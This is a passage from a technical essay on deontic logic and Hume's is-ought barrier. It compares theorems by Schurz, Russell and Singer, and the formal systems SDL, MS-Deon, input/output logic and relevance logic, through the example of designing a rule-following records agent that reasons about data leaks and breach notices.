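Schurz also examined a simpler claim, the special Hume thesis, which covers only purely normative conclusions. He found that it fails in some logics even without bridge principles. Gratzl and Pavlović (2023), in *Is, Ought, and Cut*, prove it for a range of deontic logics by showing that these logics' proof systems don't need the cut rule, which lets a proof use an intermediate result that appears in neither the premises nor the conclusion. Without cut, a proof contains only parts of its premises and conclusion,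 so no intermediate result can link purely factual premises to a purely normative conclusion. The result also holds in reverse, from purely normative premises to purely factual conclusions. Neither direction covers mixed formulas such as f ∨ O¬k. SDL can therefore still derive "there is no court order" from Ok and c → P¬k, because the second premise is mixed.

Schurz needs an agreed list of normative expressions, and Russell objects that people who dispute Hume's thesis often disagree about which expressions belong on it. The list is easy to give for the records agent's formal language, since it contains only O, P and F. But a predicate such as "mishandled" would pass as descriptive even if the glossary defined it by what one ought not to do.

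### Changing the norms

Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, classify sentences by what happens to their truth values when the norms change. Their models contain a set of worlds, one of which is actual, and some of which are acceptable. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, explains the two ways in which they vary a model. A normative translation changes which worlds are acceptable. A normative extension adds new worlds, some of which may be acceptable. This gives two classes:

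- A sentence is descriptive if, whenever it is true in a model, it stays true under every translation.
- A sentence is normative if, whenever it is true in a model, some translation or extension makes it false.

The theorem is that no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. The proof starts with a model where the premises are true. If the conclusion is also true there, some translation or extension of the model makes it false while the premises stay true, so the conclusion does not follow.

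The sentence f ∨ O¬k is neither normative nor descriptive. When the log is full, no change in the norms can make it false, so it is not normative. When the log is not full and O¬k is true, a translation can make it false, so it is not descriptive.

The first of Vranas's two objections is that the proof assumes descriptive sentences stay true when worlds are added. "Necessarily k" may not, since k may be false in a new world. The sentence is still descriptive by the definition, and in these models it entails Ok, so the theorem fails once the language can express necessity. Russell suggested to Vranas that an acceptable world might not be a possible one, but Vranas finds this implausible.

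The second objection, which Russell later accepted, is that the definition leaves out conditional rules such as "Every citizen ought to vote". One might defend the omission on the grounds that such rules can follow from facts. If nobody is a citizen, it follows that every citizen ought to vote. Vranas replies that the same fact also implies that every citizen ought to murder. He would rather count these inferences as vacuous, as Schurz does, than leave the rules out.

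Russell's 2022 paper removes both problems by redefining normative sentences. A sentence is normative if it is true in at least one model and some change in which worlds are acceptable would make it false in that model. All other sentences are descriptive, so every sentence is one or the other. The table shows how this applies to f ∨ O¬k.

| Log in the actual world | Record in all acceptable worlds | O¬k | f ∨ O¬k |
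|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Out | True | True |
| Full | In | False | True |
| Not full | Out | True | True |
| Not full | In | False | False |

The disjunction is normative because it is true in one of the last two rows and false in the other, and those rows differ only in their norms. If f is a premise, only the first two rows remain. The disjunction is true in both, but O¬k is true in only one, so f entails the disjunction but not the duty O¬k.

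The new theorem makes an exception for such cases. Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, in every model of the premises, the conclusion stays true however we change which worlds are acceptable. Otherwise, some such change makes the conclusion false in a model of the premises. The premises remain true because they are descriptive, so they do not entail the conclusion.

Singer gets a similar result from a weaker assumption, that a sentence is true or false relative to a possible world and a normative standard. A sentence is norm-invariant if, whenever it is true at a world under one standard, it is true there under every standard. Singer proves that if consistent, norm-invariant premises entail a conclusion, then the conjunction of the premises and the conclusion is norm-invariant too, because it is equivalent to the premises alone. The sentence f ∨ O¬k is not norm-invariant,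 so Singer counts it as normative. But f ∧ (f ∨ O¬k) is equivalent to f, so the disjunction is not "relevantly normative" when f is the premise, as it constrains the agent only in situations that f excludes.

Singer also explains why such an argument cannot settle what to do. Suppose an agent has not decided whether to release a record. It thinks at least two combinations of world and standard are possible, one that calls for release and one that allows it to keep the record. If the agent accepts some norm-invariant premises, they are true in both worlds under every standard. Whatever follows from them is also true for both combinations, so the argument rules out neither and leaves the agent as undecided as before.

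One can object that these theorems are trivial. Leaving the acceptable worlds unchanged counts as one of the possible changes, so Russell's exception already implies that the conclusion follows from the premises. Her theorem is then close to the truism that facts entail no norm unless they entail it. Humberstone's *A Farewell to Fragility* quotes her reply to critics who find the result too simple, which is that Hume's law was always an intuitive principle and a formal version of it should be easy to grasp. This does not answer the objection that the exception repeats what it is meant to explain. A designer can still use the exception to test whether some facts settle a duty, by keeping the facts fixed, varying the norms and seeing whether the duty disappears.

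### The comparison with other barriers

Russell compares Hume's law with other claims that one kind of statement does not follow from another. The fact that record 17 is inside does not entail that every record is inside, and facts about the log up to today do not entail that it will be full tomorrow. Few people dispute these barriers to inference, yet both face counterexamples like Prior's. "Record 17 is inside" entails "record 17 is inside or every record is inside", and that disjunction, together with the premise that record 17 is not inside, entails that every record is inside. Nobody concludes from this that one can learn about all records from a single one. If one repair works for every barrier, the counterexamples do not threaten Hume's law in particular, and the undisputed barriers support it.

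The repair uses a different kind of change for each barrier. Adding a record that is outside makes "every record is inside" false without affecting record 17. Replacing the actual future with another possible one makes "the log will be full tomorrow" false without affecting today's log.

The exception in the 2022 theorem came from a barrier for sentences with words such as "I" and "here". The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods on different mountains who know every truth that can be stated without such words. Neither can deduce "I live on the tallest mountain". But if everyone lives on a mountain, each can deduce "I live on a mountain", because this is true whoever says it. In the same way, if the log is necessarily always full, it will be full tomorrow, whichever possible future comes about.

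Pigden (2025) reviews Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*, which gives a single proof for all these barriers in a logic that combines quantifiers, necessity, time, obligation and words such as "I". Pigden concedes that his own theorem cannot unify the barriers in this way, because it does not cover logical expressions such as "all".

Pigden also argues that Hume's law does not show that moral claims lack truth values. Universal claims cannot be derived from particular ones, yet this does not show that universal claims are neither true nor false, and Russell's proof treats the two failures of derivation alike. Schurz's theorem worries Pigden more, because it depends on features of "ought" itself and so might support the view that moral claims are not statements of fact. Establishing that view would take a further argument, since the theorem only concerns what follows from what. Whether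 moral claims have truth values matters little for the records agent, because the company's rules determine whether Ob is true or false.

He also considers the view that the non-moral facts necessarily fix the moral ones, which is another threat to Hume's law. He replies that even if a conditional linking the two is necessary, it is not a truth of logic, so a valid argument from non-moral facts to moral ones must include it as a premise. For a designer, this reply works only if the logic's axioms exclude such conditionals.

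### What happens when the logic contains a bridge principle

Schurz's replacement property fails in a logic that needs a bridge principle among its axioms. With "ought implies can", the fact ¬◇k yields ¬Ok. If k could be replaced by ¬k under O, ¬◇k would also yield ¬O¬k. It does not, because a duty that the record be outside is consistent with the principle when the record cannot be inside, so the conclusion ¬Ok is about k in particular.

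Russell gives two reasons for rejecting the reply that ¬Ok is merely the absence of a norm. First, on her definition, the negation of a normative sentence is always normative, because the change that makes a sentence false can also be reversed. Second, "ought implies can" has other consequences that contain no negation. For example, if the agent cannot avoid sending the report, it follows that the agent is permitted to send it (□m; therefore Pm).

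How much a designer loses depends on the principle.

| Axiom added to SDL | Inference from facts alone | Effect on the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Op → ◇p | ¬◇k; therefore ¬Ok | Releases it from a duty it cannot fulfil |
| □p → Op | □¬k; therefore O¬k | Gives it a duty it cannot breach |
| p → Op | ¬k; therefore O¬k | Makes every leak obligatory, and violations impossible |

Schurz shows that the first principle does limited damage. If it allows facts to yield a duty to act, the same facts imply that the agent performs the act. Russell's models make the first two principles valid, because every acceptable world is a possible world and there is at least one of them. A similar limit applies there, and it takes only a few steps to prove:

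1. Suppose some descriptive facts yield Oq, where q contains no deontic operator.
2. Take any model of the facts and any world w in it, and make w the only acceptable world. The facts remain true, because they are descriptive.
3. Oq is then true, so q is true at w.
4. Since w could be any world in the model, q is true at all of them, and the facts yield □q.

A duty therefore follows from facts alone only when its content is inevitable. By the same steps, facts alone rule out a duty only when its content is impossible.

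Such conclusions cannot direct the agent's choices, but after an irreversible leak they can still hide the breach from an audit.

The third row lacks even this limit. If ¬k yields O¬k, then D rules out Ok, so whenever the record is out, the agent had no duty to keep it in. A designer is unlikely to write p → Op deliberately, but an engine that learns rules by assuming that normal practice is required could contain something close to it.

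A company rule can have a similar effect if the designer builds it into the logic. Suppose the engine's code treats the rule ¬k → Ob as a law of logic rather than as a premise, as it should. Then ¬k alone yields Ob, a specific duty that the agent can breach. The axiom is not a bridge principle by Schurz's definition, since no letter occurs both inside and outside the scope of O. But his theorem does not rule out this derivation, because it concerns axiom schemata, which hold for all sentences alike.

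Russell's limited theorem still holds with any of these axioms, which makes it easy to misread. She observes that changing the logic also changes which sentences count as normative, and warns that the resulting classification may be implausible or futile. If the notice rule is an axiom, Ob is true in every permissible model where the record has leaked. The inference from ¬k to Ob then falls under the theorem's exception, so the theorem still holds but no longer gives the protection the designer wanted. Singer's proof, by contrast, assumes that any world can go with any standard. If "ought implies can" were a logical truth, no standard that required k could go with a world where k is impossible. "The record can no longer be inside" would then exclude some standards, so it would no longer be norm-invariant and Singer's theorem would not cover inferences from it.

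### What an engineer can rely on

Suppose an engine reasons in SDL, without bridge principles, from consistent facts and no rules. By Schurz's theorem, it cannot derive Ob, Pb or ¬Ob. It cannot derive Ob ∨ Om either, because replacing b and m with contradictions would make both disjuncts false. The only sentences about duties it can derive are theorems and sentences whose deontic content is replaceable, such as f ∨ O¬k. If the engine reports Ob with no company rule among its premises, the facts contradict each other, the axioms or definitions contain a norm, or the program has a bug.

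The guarantee applies to a set of premises as a whole. In her 2023 book, Russell calls a set of premises descriptive if, whenever all its members are true, changing the norms leaves them all true. Humberstone objects that this departs from Hume's law, which was about individual sentences. The change does not weaken the guarantee for the engineer, since a set whose members are all descriptive is itself descriptive. But a descriptive set can also contain a normative sentence. For example, the set containing f and f ∨ O¬k is descriptive because its members are together equivalent to f, although f ∨ O¬k is normative by itself.

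Deleting f while keeping the disjunction f ∨ O¬k turns a descriptive set of premises into a normative one. If the engine later adds ¬f and derives O¬k, this violates no theorem, because the premises are no longer purely factual. The guarantee that no substantive duty follows from facts alone holds after updates only if the engineer applies it to the dated facts and company rules, not to stored conclusions.

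The theorems also don't cover engines that draw conclusions from the absence of a rule. Singer restricts his result to deductive arguments, because a logic that goes beyond its premises could permit an inference from "snow is white" to a duty to give to charity. A default-allow engine goes beyond its premises too, so it would permit everything if its rulebook were empty. The remedy is to deny by default, and restricting disjunction introduction would make no difference.

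## Keeping facts and norms apart in the language, and what can no longer be said

An engine can derive f ∨ O¬k only if its language contains that sentence. Instead of tracking what supports each mixed sentence, a designer could leave the rules of inference alone and change the grammar so that no connective joins a factual sentence to a deontic one. Restricting only what O applies to, as the 2026 doxastic logic does, still allows mixed sentences such as q → O(b|¬k), so the grammar has to restrict "or" and "if ... then" themselves. But people also need those words to tell an agent about its duties.

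### Separate sorts for actions, norms and propositions

Around 1970, Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed a logic of norms and a separate logic of norm-propositions, which report what norms there are. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, gives axioms for both. Goranko puts norms and propositions into one language, MS-Deon, which has three sorts of expression:

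- Actions, such as "notify". Actions combine into sequences, choices and parallel performances. The expression [stit]φ is the action of bringing it about that φ, described only by its effect.
- Norms, which apply to actions. Ought(notify) covers everyone, Oughtᵢ(notify) covers agent i, and Ought(leaked(x), notify) covers every agent x that has leaked a record. Perm and Proh work in the same way for permissions and prohibitions.
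- Propositions, which are true or false. Some are ordinary facts. Others are about actions and norms, such as Performᵢ(notify), "i sends the notice", InForce(N), "norm N is in force", and Satᵢ(N), "i complies with N".

Special rules lead from one sort to another. In Goranko's example, Pippi is 21 and buys beer from a liquor store, where anyone over 20 may buy alcohol. With "buy" for the action of buying beer there, the derivation runs:

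1. Perform(buy), for Pippi: a proposition.
2. Perm(over20(x), buy): a conditional norm.
3. over20(Pippi): a proposition.
4. Perm(buy), for Pippi: a norm, from lines 2 and 3.
5. Legal(buy), for Pippi: a proposition, from lines 1 and 4.

The step to line 4 derives a norm by factual detachment. The step to line 5 uses the rule that if an agent performs an action it may perform, the performance is legal. Goranko's own version of the last step omits line 1, although his general rule requires it.

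The engine handles violations in much the same way. It derives Oughtᵢ(notify) from Ought(leaked(x), notify) and the fact that i, the records agent, has leaked a record. If i sends no notice, another rule gives ¬Satᵢ(Oughtᵢ(notify)), which an audit log can store as a true statement about a breach.

Let "release" be the action of releasing the record. The expression f ∨ Oughtᵢ(release) is ungrammatical because this "or" joins only propositions, and Oughtᵢ(release) is a norm. A separate "or" joins norms to norms, but Goranko leaves its exact meaning open. Prior's inference therefore can't go from f to a disjunction that contains a norm.

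### How the mixed sentence returns

InForce(N) is a proposition, and Goranko lets propositions of every kind combine freely. This is enough to rebuild both of Prior's inferences:

1. f, on Monday.
2. f ∨ InForce(Oughtᵢ(release)), from line 1 by disjunction introduction.
3. ¬f, on Tuesday, after an administrator has emptied the log.
4. InForce(Oughtᵢ(release)), from lines 2 and 3 by disjunctive syllogism.

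An engine that stored line 2 and replaced f with ¬f still has the same problem. Line 4 only reports a norm, but this doesn't help. Goranko writes a norm N as shorthand for InForce(N) in his rules between sorts, so a rule that takes a norm as a premise will accept line 4. He also expects that an engine could translate every norm into an InForce proposition, reason with ordinary propositional logic, and reach the same results. If he is right, the sorts prevent some badly formed expressions but no inference of Prior's kind.

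A designer could ban connectives between InForce propositions and ordinary facts, but Goranko needs such combinations. To state a conditional norm for one particular agent, he uses a property that only this agent has. If there is no such property, he takes the mixed proposition φ(i) → InForce(Oughtᵢ(α)) and forms the norm that someone ought to see to it that this proposition is true. This norm is weaker than a conditional norm. A duty to make a conditional true doesn't make it true, so the fact φ(i) and the new norm don't yield Oughtᵢ(α). An agent could also comply by making φ(i) false.

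The semantics contains two more routes from facts to norms, and neither involves "or". A conditional norm Ought(leaked(x), delete) is in force in a state if deleting is obligatory there for every agent that has leaked a record. When no agent has leaked one, this condition holds vacuously, so both the norm and its opposite, Proh(leaked(x), delete), are in force. Vranas's example about citizens and voting has the same form. The vacuous norm normally goes out of force as soon as a record leaks, because it then holds only if the agent that leaked the record actually has a duty to delete. An engine that saved the norm beforehand would still apply it and delete something. The remedy is to list the conditional norms in the model instead of calculating them from the duties agents happen to have.

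The other route is a version of "ought implies can". In Goranko's models, an agent's obligatory actions are all permitted, and its permitted and forbidden actions are all available to it. He allows the language to include sentences about ability, in which case "i cannot send the notice" implies that i is neither obliged nor forbidden to send it. So while an agent has lost its network connection, it is not forbidden to send records out.

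Goranko writes that his sorts naturally block Prior's "paradoxes of derived obligation", which are easy to confuse with Prior's dilemma but are a separate problem. The paradoxes concern commitment, which von Wright had expressed as O(p → q), "doing p commits one to doing q". In SDL, O(p → q) follows from Fp, so if leaking data is forbidden, then leaking it commits the agent to deleting a record, or to anything else. Goranko leaves the demonstration to future work, and no follow-up seems to have supplied it. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (2023) covers the related question of how norms about actions connect to norms about the states they lead to.

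The claim is plausible for the rules he gives. Commitment has its own form in MS-Deon, Ought(leaked(x), delete), and none of his sample rules derives a formula of that form from Proh(release). But this is due to the separate form for conditional norms, which the ranking logics also have, rather than to the sorts. The vacuous norms also bring back part of the paradox, because as long as nobody has leaked a record, it is true in the models that a leak commits the agent to every action.

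### What comes out when there are no norms

Input/output logic has a stricter grammar. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x) and computes duties from facts. A pair is not a formula, so no connective can apply to it. Both a and x are ordinary factual sentences, and x becomes a duty by appearing in the engine's output.

Simple output is out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))). Suppose the company has issued no norms:

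1. N is empty, so N(Cn(A)) is empty whatever A contains, because there is no pair whose condition the facts could meet.
2. The output is therefore Cn(∅), the set of tautologies.

Reusable output also produces only tautologies when N is empty, because it is the intersection of sets of the form Cn(N(B)), each of which is then Cn(∅). The two operations that reason by cases are also intersections of sets of this form, so the same holds for them.

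This guarantee is stronger than the theorems of Schurz and Russell for SDL, and it takes two lines to prove. It needs no exception for irrelevant or vacuous conclusions, because the language has none. It also holds when the facts are inconsistent. If one sensor reports f and another ¬f, SDL derives O¬k, but an input/output engine without norms still produces only tautologies.

Disjunction introduction still applies, but separately to facts and to duties. The fact f yields the fact f ∨ d, which can meet the condition of a norm, and the duty k yields the duty k ∨ d. The rule cannot be used to derive the duty f ∨ d from the fact f. Makinson and van der Torre describe logic in this framework as a "secretarial assistant" to the norms, because it prepares the facts before the norms are applied and unpacks the duties afterward.

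The protection against contradictory facts weakens once the company issues norms. Everything follows from f and ¬f, so every norm's condition is met. With the keep-in, no-notice and notice rules, simple output then contains k, b and ¬b, and hence every sentence. If the rulebook never imposed conflicting duties, the agent might send an unnecessary notice, but it would not acquire a duty that no rule mentions.

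### Throughput

The guarantee depends on keeping the facts out of the output. Makinson and van der Torre introduced the framework in *Input/output logics* (2000), and the abstract lists this exclusion as a feature of the processes they wanted to model. Their 2003 overview also describes versions with throughput, which include a pair (a, a) for every sentence a, so every input is also an output.

With throughput and no norms, simple output is Cn(A), the facts and all their consequences. Read as a list of duties, this output would require the log to be full because it is full. It would also contain f ∨ ¬k, so disjunction introduction now does lead from a fact to a duty. After a leak, the output contains both the fact ¬k and the duty k, and this contradiction entails every sentence. Adding p → Op to SDL causes similar problems.

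When an operation has both throughput and reasoning by cases, it treats norms as ordinary conditionals. Makinson and van der Torre prove that the output is then Cn(m(N) ∪ A), where m(N) contains the conditional a → x for each norm (a, x). An ordinary conditional also works backwards, from ¬x to ¬a. Under the notice rule (¬k, b), if the agent has sent no notice, ¬b is among the facts, and the engine derives k from ¬k → b and ¬b. The output would then include the claim that the record is safely inside, because the agent forgot to send a notice. Farjami and Pasetto, in *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL*, present it as an advantage of input/output logic that it doesn't reduce conditional norms to truth-functional implications, and combining throughput with reasoning by cases gives up that advantage.

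Throughput suits reasoning about what to believe, where the evidence should remain among the conclusions. Makinson and van der Torre show that, with throughput, reusable output and a consistency constraint, the framework comes very close to Raymond Reiter's default logic, a standard logic for beliefs with exceptions. A single program could therefore do both jobs, with throughput on when the agent estimates whether a record has leaked and off when it works out its duties. Two separate programs would be safer, since leaving throughput on by mistake would turn every belief into a duty.

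The ranking logics have a principle related to throughput, O(A|A). In a 2017 survey in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Parent and van der Torre object that this principle interferes with recording violations, though they report that its defenders dismiss it as a harmless borderline case. One would like to write O(k|¬k), "given that the record is out, it ought to be in". But O(A|A) gives O(¬k|¬k), and the two combine into a duty to bring about a contradiction, which these logics rule out for any condition that can be true. Simple output without throughput avoids this problem because k stays in the output after a leak.

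### What the agent can no longer record

Suppose a compliance officer who has seen part of the file on one transfer tells the agent, "Either the recipient was a partner or a breach notice is owed." In SDL, the agent records this as r ∨ Ob, where r stands for "the recipient was a partner". If the agent later learns that the recipient was not a partner, it infers Ob by disjunctive syllogism and sends the notice. This is Prior's second inference, and here the company needs the agent to make it.

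An agent that stores only facts and pairs has no entry with this meaning. The nearest candidates behave as follows.

| Entry | What it means | After the agent learns ¬r |
|---|---|---|
| The fact r ∨ b | The recipient was a partner, or the agent has sent a notice | The agent believes it has already sent the notice |
| The norm (⊤, r ∨ b) | It ought to be that the recipient was a partner or the agent sends a notice | The duty r ∨ b remains, and b alone does not follow |
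| The norm (¬r, b) | If the recipient was not a partner, the agent must send a notice | The agent must send the notice |

The last entry results in the notice being sent, but it isn't equivalent to the officer's report. Suppose the legal department confirms that no notice is owed. Then r ∨ Ob and ¬Ob together imply that the recipient was a partner, which the agent may need to know for its monthly report. The pair doesn't allow this inference. The entry also makes an employee's statement about one transfer part of the rulebook, which only the company should be able to amend. If she has made a mistake, correcting it requires repealing a norm that was never enacted.

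A more refined grammar wouldn't solve this, because the officer's r ∨ Ob has the same form as the sentence the engine would derive from r alone. A language that contains one therefore contains the other. They differ only in what supports them, which grammatical rules don't take into account.

The language also can't express some unmixed sentences, such as the denial of a conditional norm. A lawyer might tell the agent that no rule requires a notice after a disclosure to a partner. The agent can't store this, because a pair can't be negated. Its engine can check that its own rules don't produce b from r, but if its copy of the rulebook is incomplete, the lawyer's statement adds information that the check can't provide. The engine could instead store an explicit permission to send no notice in such a case, but the absence of a requirement doesn't mean that the company has granted permission.

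Languages that can negate a conditional norm don't always do it correctly. In SDL, ¬(r → Ob) is equivalent to r ∧ ¬Ob, so anyone who denies the rule also asserts that the recipient was a partner. MS-Deon has the sentence ¬InForce(Ought(φ(x), α)), but its semantics make this true only if some agent satisfies φ and has no duty to do α. So the lawyer could not deny that there is a rule for leaking agents without implying that some agent has leaked a record. Of the languages considered so far, the ranking logics handle this best, because ¬O(b|r) leaves open whether r is true.

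Pairs also cannot express norms about norms. A company may want to forbid a sales manager, s, from issuing a rule that tells the records agent, i, to release files. In MS-Deon this is Prohₛ([stit]InForce(Oughtᵢ(release))), which prohibits s from bringing that rule into force. Likewise, Oughtⱼ([stit]Satᵢ(N)) gives a monitoring agent, j, the duty to ensure that the records agent complies with N. Both formulas are useful to a company that runs several agents under several managers. With pairs, the designer must put such limits on authority outside the logic, in the program that accepts new rules.

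In the language of pairs, one duty or permission also can't be the condition of another. The *Journal of Applied Logics* survey gives "if a is permitted, then b is obligatory" as a form it lacks. Joshi and colleagues' rule about installing software has this form, and so does the defeasible version of the notice rule, which has the duty Ok among its conditions.

Reusable output feeds duties back in as conditions, but it treats them as facts. A norm with the condition b then applies both when the agent owes a notice and when it has sent one, so it cannot express a rule that depends on the difference, such as "if a notice is owed, tell the operator".

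| What someone wants to record | SDL | Ranking logics | MS-Deon | Defeasible deontic rules | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or a duty, r ∨ Ob | Yes | Yes | Yes, with InForce | No | No |
| The denial of a conditional norm | Only if its condition is true | Yes | Only if some agent meets its condition | No | No |
| A norm about a norm | Yes | Yes, with little effect | Yes | No | No |
| A duty as the condition of another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
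| Can the engine derive a fact-or-duty sentence from a fact? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with InForce | No | No |

One attempt to recover some of this is Farjami's *Discursive Input/Output Logic* (2020), which defines input/output operations over logics other than classical logic, and nested operations. If the designer chose SDL as the underlying logic, the officer's r ∨ Ob could be an input. The engine would then also derive f ∨ O¬k from f on the input side, and that sentence could meet a norm's condition. An empty rulebook would still produce only theorems of the underlying logic, because the argument about Cn(∅) doesn't depend on which logic defines Cn.

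### Splitting one rule into many

Defeasible deontic logic keeps duties as conditions but allows only lists of conditions, all of which must hold. To use a condition of the form "fact or duty", a designer has to split the rule. Suppose ten regional offices oversee the company, and the agent must alert the legal department if, for every office, either that office has opened an inquiry or the agent has a duty to notify it. Let qⱼ stand for "office j has opened an inquiry", bⱼ for "the agent notifies office j", and x for "the agent alerts the legal department". With only two offices, the condition is (q₁ ∨ Ob₁) ∧ (q₂ ∨ Ob₂), and the designer writes four rules:

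- q₁, q₂ ⇒O x
- q₁, Ob₂ ⇒O x
- Ob₁, q₂ ⇒O x
- Ob₁, Ob₂ ⇒O x

Each office doubles the number of rules, because every existing rule needs one version with the inquiry and one with the duty. A condition with n such clauses therefore takes 2ⁿ rules, which is 1,024 for ten offices and more than a million for twenty.

No other choice of lists would reduce the number of rules. Some rule must apply when exactly one half of each clause holds, say the inquiry for some offices and the duty for the rest. If that rule's list left out the half that holds for office 3, the rule would still apply after that half became false, although the third clause would then fail. So the list must name, for each office, the half that holds. There are 2ⁿ such situations, and each needs its own rule.

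A computer can easily handle the ten-office theory's 1,024 rules. For the linear-time algorithm, a theory's size is the number of rules plus the number of letter occurrences in them, which here is 1,024 + 1,024 × 11 = 12,288. The rules are harder for people to maintain. If the company decides that an inquiry by office 3 no longer counts, somebody must find and delete 512 rules, and any rule they miss will trigger alerts that nobody can explain.

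The usual remedy is to add a symbol sⱼ for each clause, meaning "clause j holds". Two rules introduce each symbol, one from qⱼ and one from Obⱼ, and a final rule imposes the duty x when s₁ to s₁₀ all hold. For n offices this takes 2n + 1 rules, so ten offices need 21, with a total size of 72. Removing inquiries by office 3 now means deleting one rule.

But sⱼ means "office j has opened an inquiry or the agent must notify it", so it is a mixed sentence. The rule from qⱼ to sⱼ is an instance of disjunction introduction. Since sⱼ contains no O, a filter that looks for deontic vocabulary will class it as a fact, and an auditor reading the log may do the same. The 21 rules are harmless by themselves, because they only allow inferences to sⱼ, not from sⱼ to a duty to notify an office.

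The officer's report needs the reverse direction. A designer could store "the recipient was a partner or a notice is owed" as a single letter s and add the rule s, ¬r ⇒O b. If another rule leads from r to s, the language again allows both of Prior's inferences, even though it has no mixed formulas. If an engine derives s from r, saves it, and later replaces r with ¬r, it will send a notice that nobody owes. The designer should therefore use separate symbols for reports and derived clauses, and recalculate the derived clauses for every decision.

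Rewriting rules to fit a grammar can also change what follows from them. Suppose an agent knows only that somebody deleted (d) or archived (a) a record. Under simple output, it must make a register entry if the rule is one pair with the condition d ∨ a, but not if the designer has split the rule into two pairs, one with the condition d and the other with the condition a.

Splitting the duty also matters when the output must be consistent with the facts. If the company's order to keep the record in and send the report is one pair, (⊤, k ∧ m), a leak makes the engine discard the whole pair, and the monthly report is no longer due. With two pairs, the duty to send the report remains. But splitting can do harm, as in an example Makinson and van der Torre discuss. A cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign. When there is a dog, the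 engine discards the first rule and requires the fence and the sign. If the designer has split the first rule into "no fence" and "no dog", the ban on fences remains and conflicts with the second rule, which leaves the engine with two incompatible sets of duties to choose from. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting every compound duty automatically, and remark that this "looks suspiciously like hacking".

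The records agent's designer already has a reason to use pairs because of how they handle leaks, and they also protect against inferences from facts alone, with no further drawbacks. Keeping f ∨ O¬k out of the store would not be reason enough to adopt pairs, since dating the facts and recording what supports each conclusion prevents the same accidents and still allows the officer's report to be expressed. Pairs cannot express the report, so an agent that uses them should pass it to a person as quoted text. If the agent has to act before anyone can read it, the engine can hold (¬r, b) as a temporary norm for that one transfer, marked with the officer's name, and delete it if she withdraws the report.

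## Weakening the rules of inference, and what can no longer be proved

An agent that stores only facts and pairs cannot record "the recipient was a partner or a breach notice is owed". A designer who wants to keep such sentences can instead change what follows from them. Prior's route from facts to duties uses disjunction introduction and then disjunctive syllogism. Russell showed that neither step refutes Hume's law, but her theorem still lets the agent use both. Some logics give up one step or the other, and each deprives the agent of an inference it may need.

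### Deleting disjunction introduction

Suppose the designer simply removes disjunction introduction from the engine's list of rules. The other classical rules still lead from f to f ∨ O¬k:

1. f, a fact.
2. Suppose ¬f ∧ ¬O¬k.
3. ¬f, from line 2.
4. ¬(¬f ∧ ¬O¬k), because line 3 contradicts line 1 and the supposition must be false.
5. f ∨ O¬k, from line 4 by De Morgan's law, which turns "not both not-A and not-B" into "A or B".

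To stop this detour, the designer must also give up line 3's step from a conjunction to one of its parts, the proof by contradiction in line 4, or De Morgan's law. Intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical proofs by contradiction, does not allow the step to line 5. But it still lets f yield the conditional ¬f → O¬k, because ¬f contradicts f and everything follows from a contradiction. If the engine saves that conditional and the log is later emptied, the engine can derive O¬k, just as it could from the disjunction.

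Many theorem provers never use disjunction introduction. To test whether f ∨ O¬k follows from f, they add the negation of f ∨ O¬k to the premises and look for a contradiction. The negation splits into ¬f and ¬O¬k, and ¬f contradicts f. To block the inference, the designer therefore has to change the consequence relation, which defines what follows from what, regardless of how a program finds it.

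### Relevance logic

In a relevance logic, "if A then B" is a theorem only if A and B have something to do with each other. The logician Nuel Belnap proposed a test called variable sharing, which requires A and B to have at least one letter in common. Classical logic fails the test because it has the theorem (f ∧ ¬f) → O¬k, whose two sides share no letter. Disjunction introduction passes because f → (f ∨ O¬k) has f on both sides. Standefer (2026), in *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered*, builds deontic logics on relevance logics, and even the weakest of these, the logic B, has A → (A ∨ B) as an axiom.

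Disjunctive syllogism has to go, because together with disjunction introduction it restores the offending theorem:

1. (f ∧ ¬f) → (f ∨ O¬k), since the contradiction implies f, and f implies the disjunction.
2. (f ∧ ¬f) → ¬f.
3. (f ∧ ¬f) → O¬k, from lines 1 and 2 by disjunctive syllogism.

The models replace possible worlds with points, where a sentence and its negation may both be true or both be untrue. Each point x has a partner x*, and ¬A is true at x when A is not true at x*. If f is true at x but not at x*, then f and ¬f are both true at x. Then f ∨ O¬k is also true at x because f is, even if O¬k is not.

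This deals with several of the records agent's problems. When two sensors disagree about the log, no duty about the record follows. If the engine saves f ∨ Od on Monday and receives ¬f on Tuesday, it cannot derive a duty to delete. It also cannot save the conditional ¬f → Od instead, because A → (¬A → B) is not a theorem even of R, one of the stronger relevance logics.

The agent can store the compliance officer's report as r ∨ Ob, but when it learns ¬r it can no longer infer Ob, so it does not notify the customer. The designer can store the report as ¬r → Ob instead, since modus ponens still works. In R this conditional is stronger than the disjunction, so somebody has to decide whether the officer meant it. If she had read a rule that requires a notice whenever the recipient is an outsider, she meant the conditional. If she knew only that the recipient was a partner, the disjunction is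 true but she had no grounds for the conditional.

The same change improves the results of the leak tests. Standefer's minimal system adds D and two further principles to a relevance logic:

- Aggregation: (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B).
- Monotonicity: if A → B is a theorem, so is OA → OB.

This system omits necessitation, so it avoids SDL's empty duties. Suppose the underlying logic is R and the conditional rules are k → O¬b and ¬k → Ob. In SDL the first rule followed from the leak, ¬k, and so was not independent, but here it does not follow. The rules are consistent with a leak, they are independent, and they yield Ob. None of the four translations in SDL achieved all three. The system still fails the oddity test, because aggregation produces O(k ∧ b), and the Ross test, because monotonicity derives O(m ∨ d) from Om.

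Chisholm's own wording, with O(k → ¬b), still leads to both Ob and O¬b in R. Standefer avoids this by choosing a weaker logic such as B, where (A ∧ (A → B)) → B is not a theorem and O¬b no longer follows. Standefer counts a set of sentences as a theory if it is closed under conjunction and the logic's provable implications. Without that theorem, a theory can contain ¬k and ¬k → Ob but not Ob, so the engine must apply modus ponens to its stored sentences as a separate step. It then derives Ob but not O¬b.

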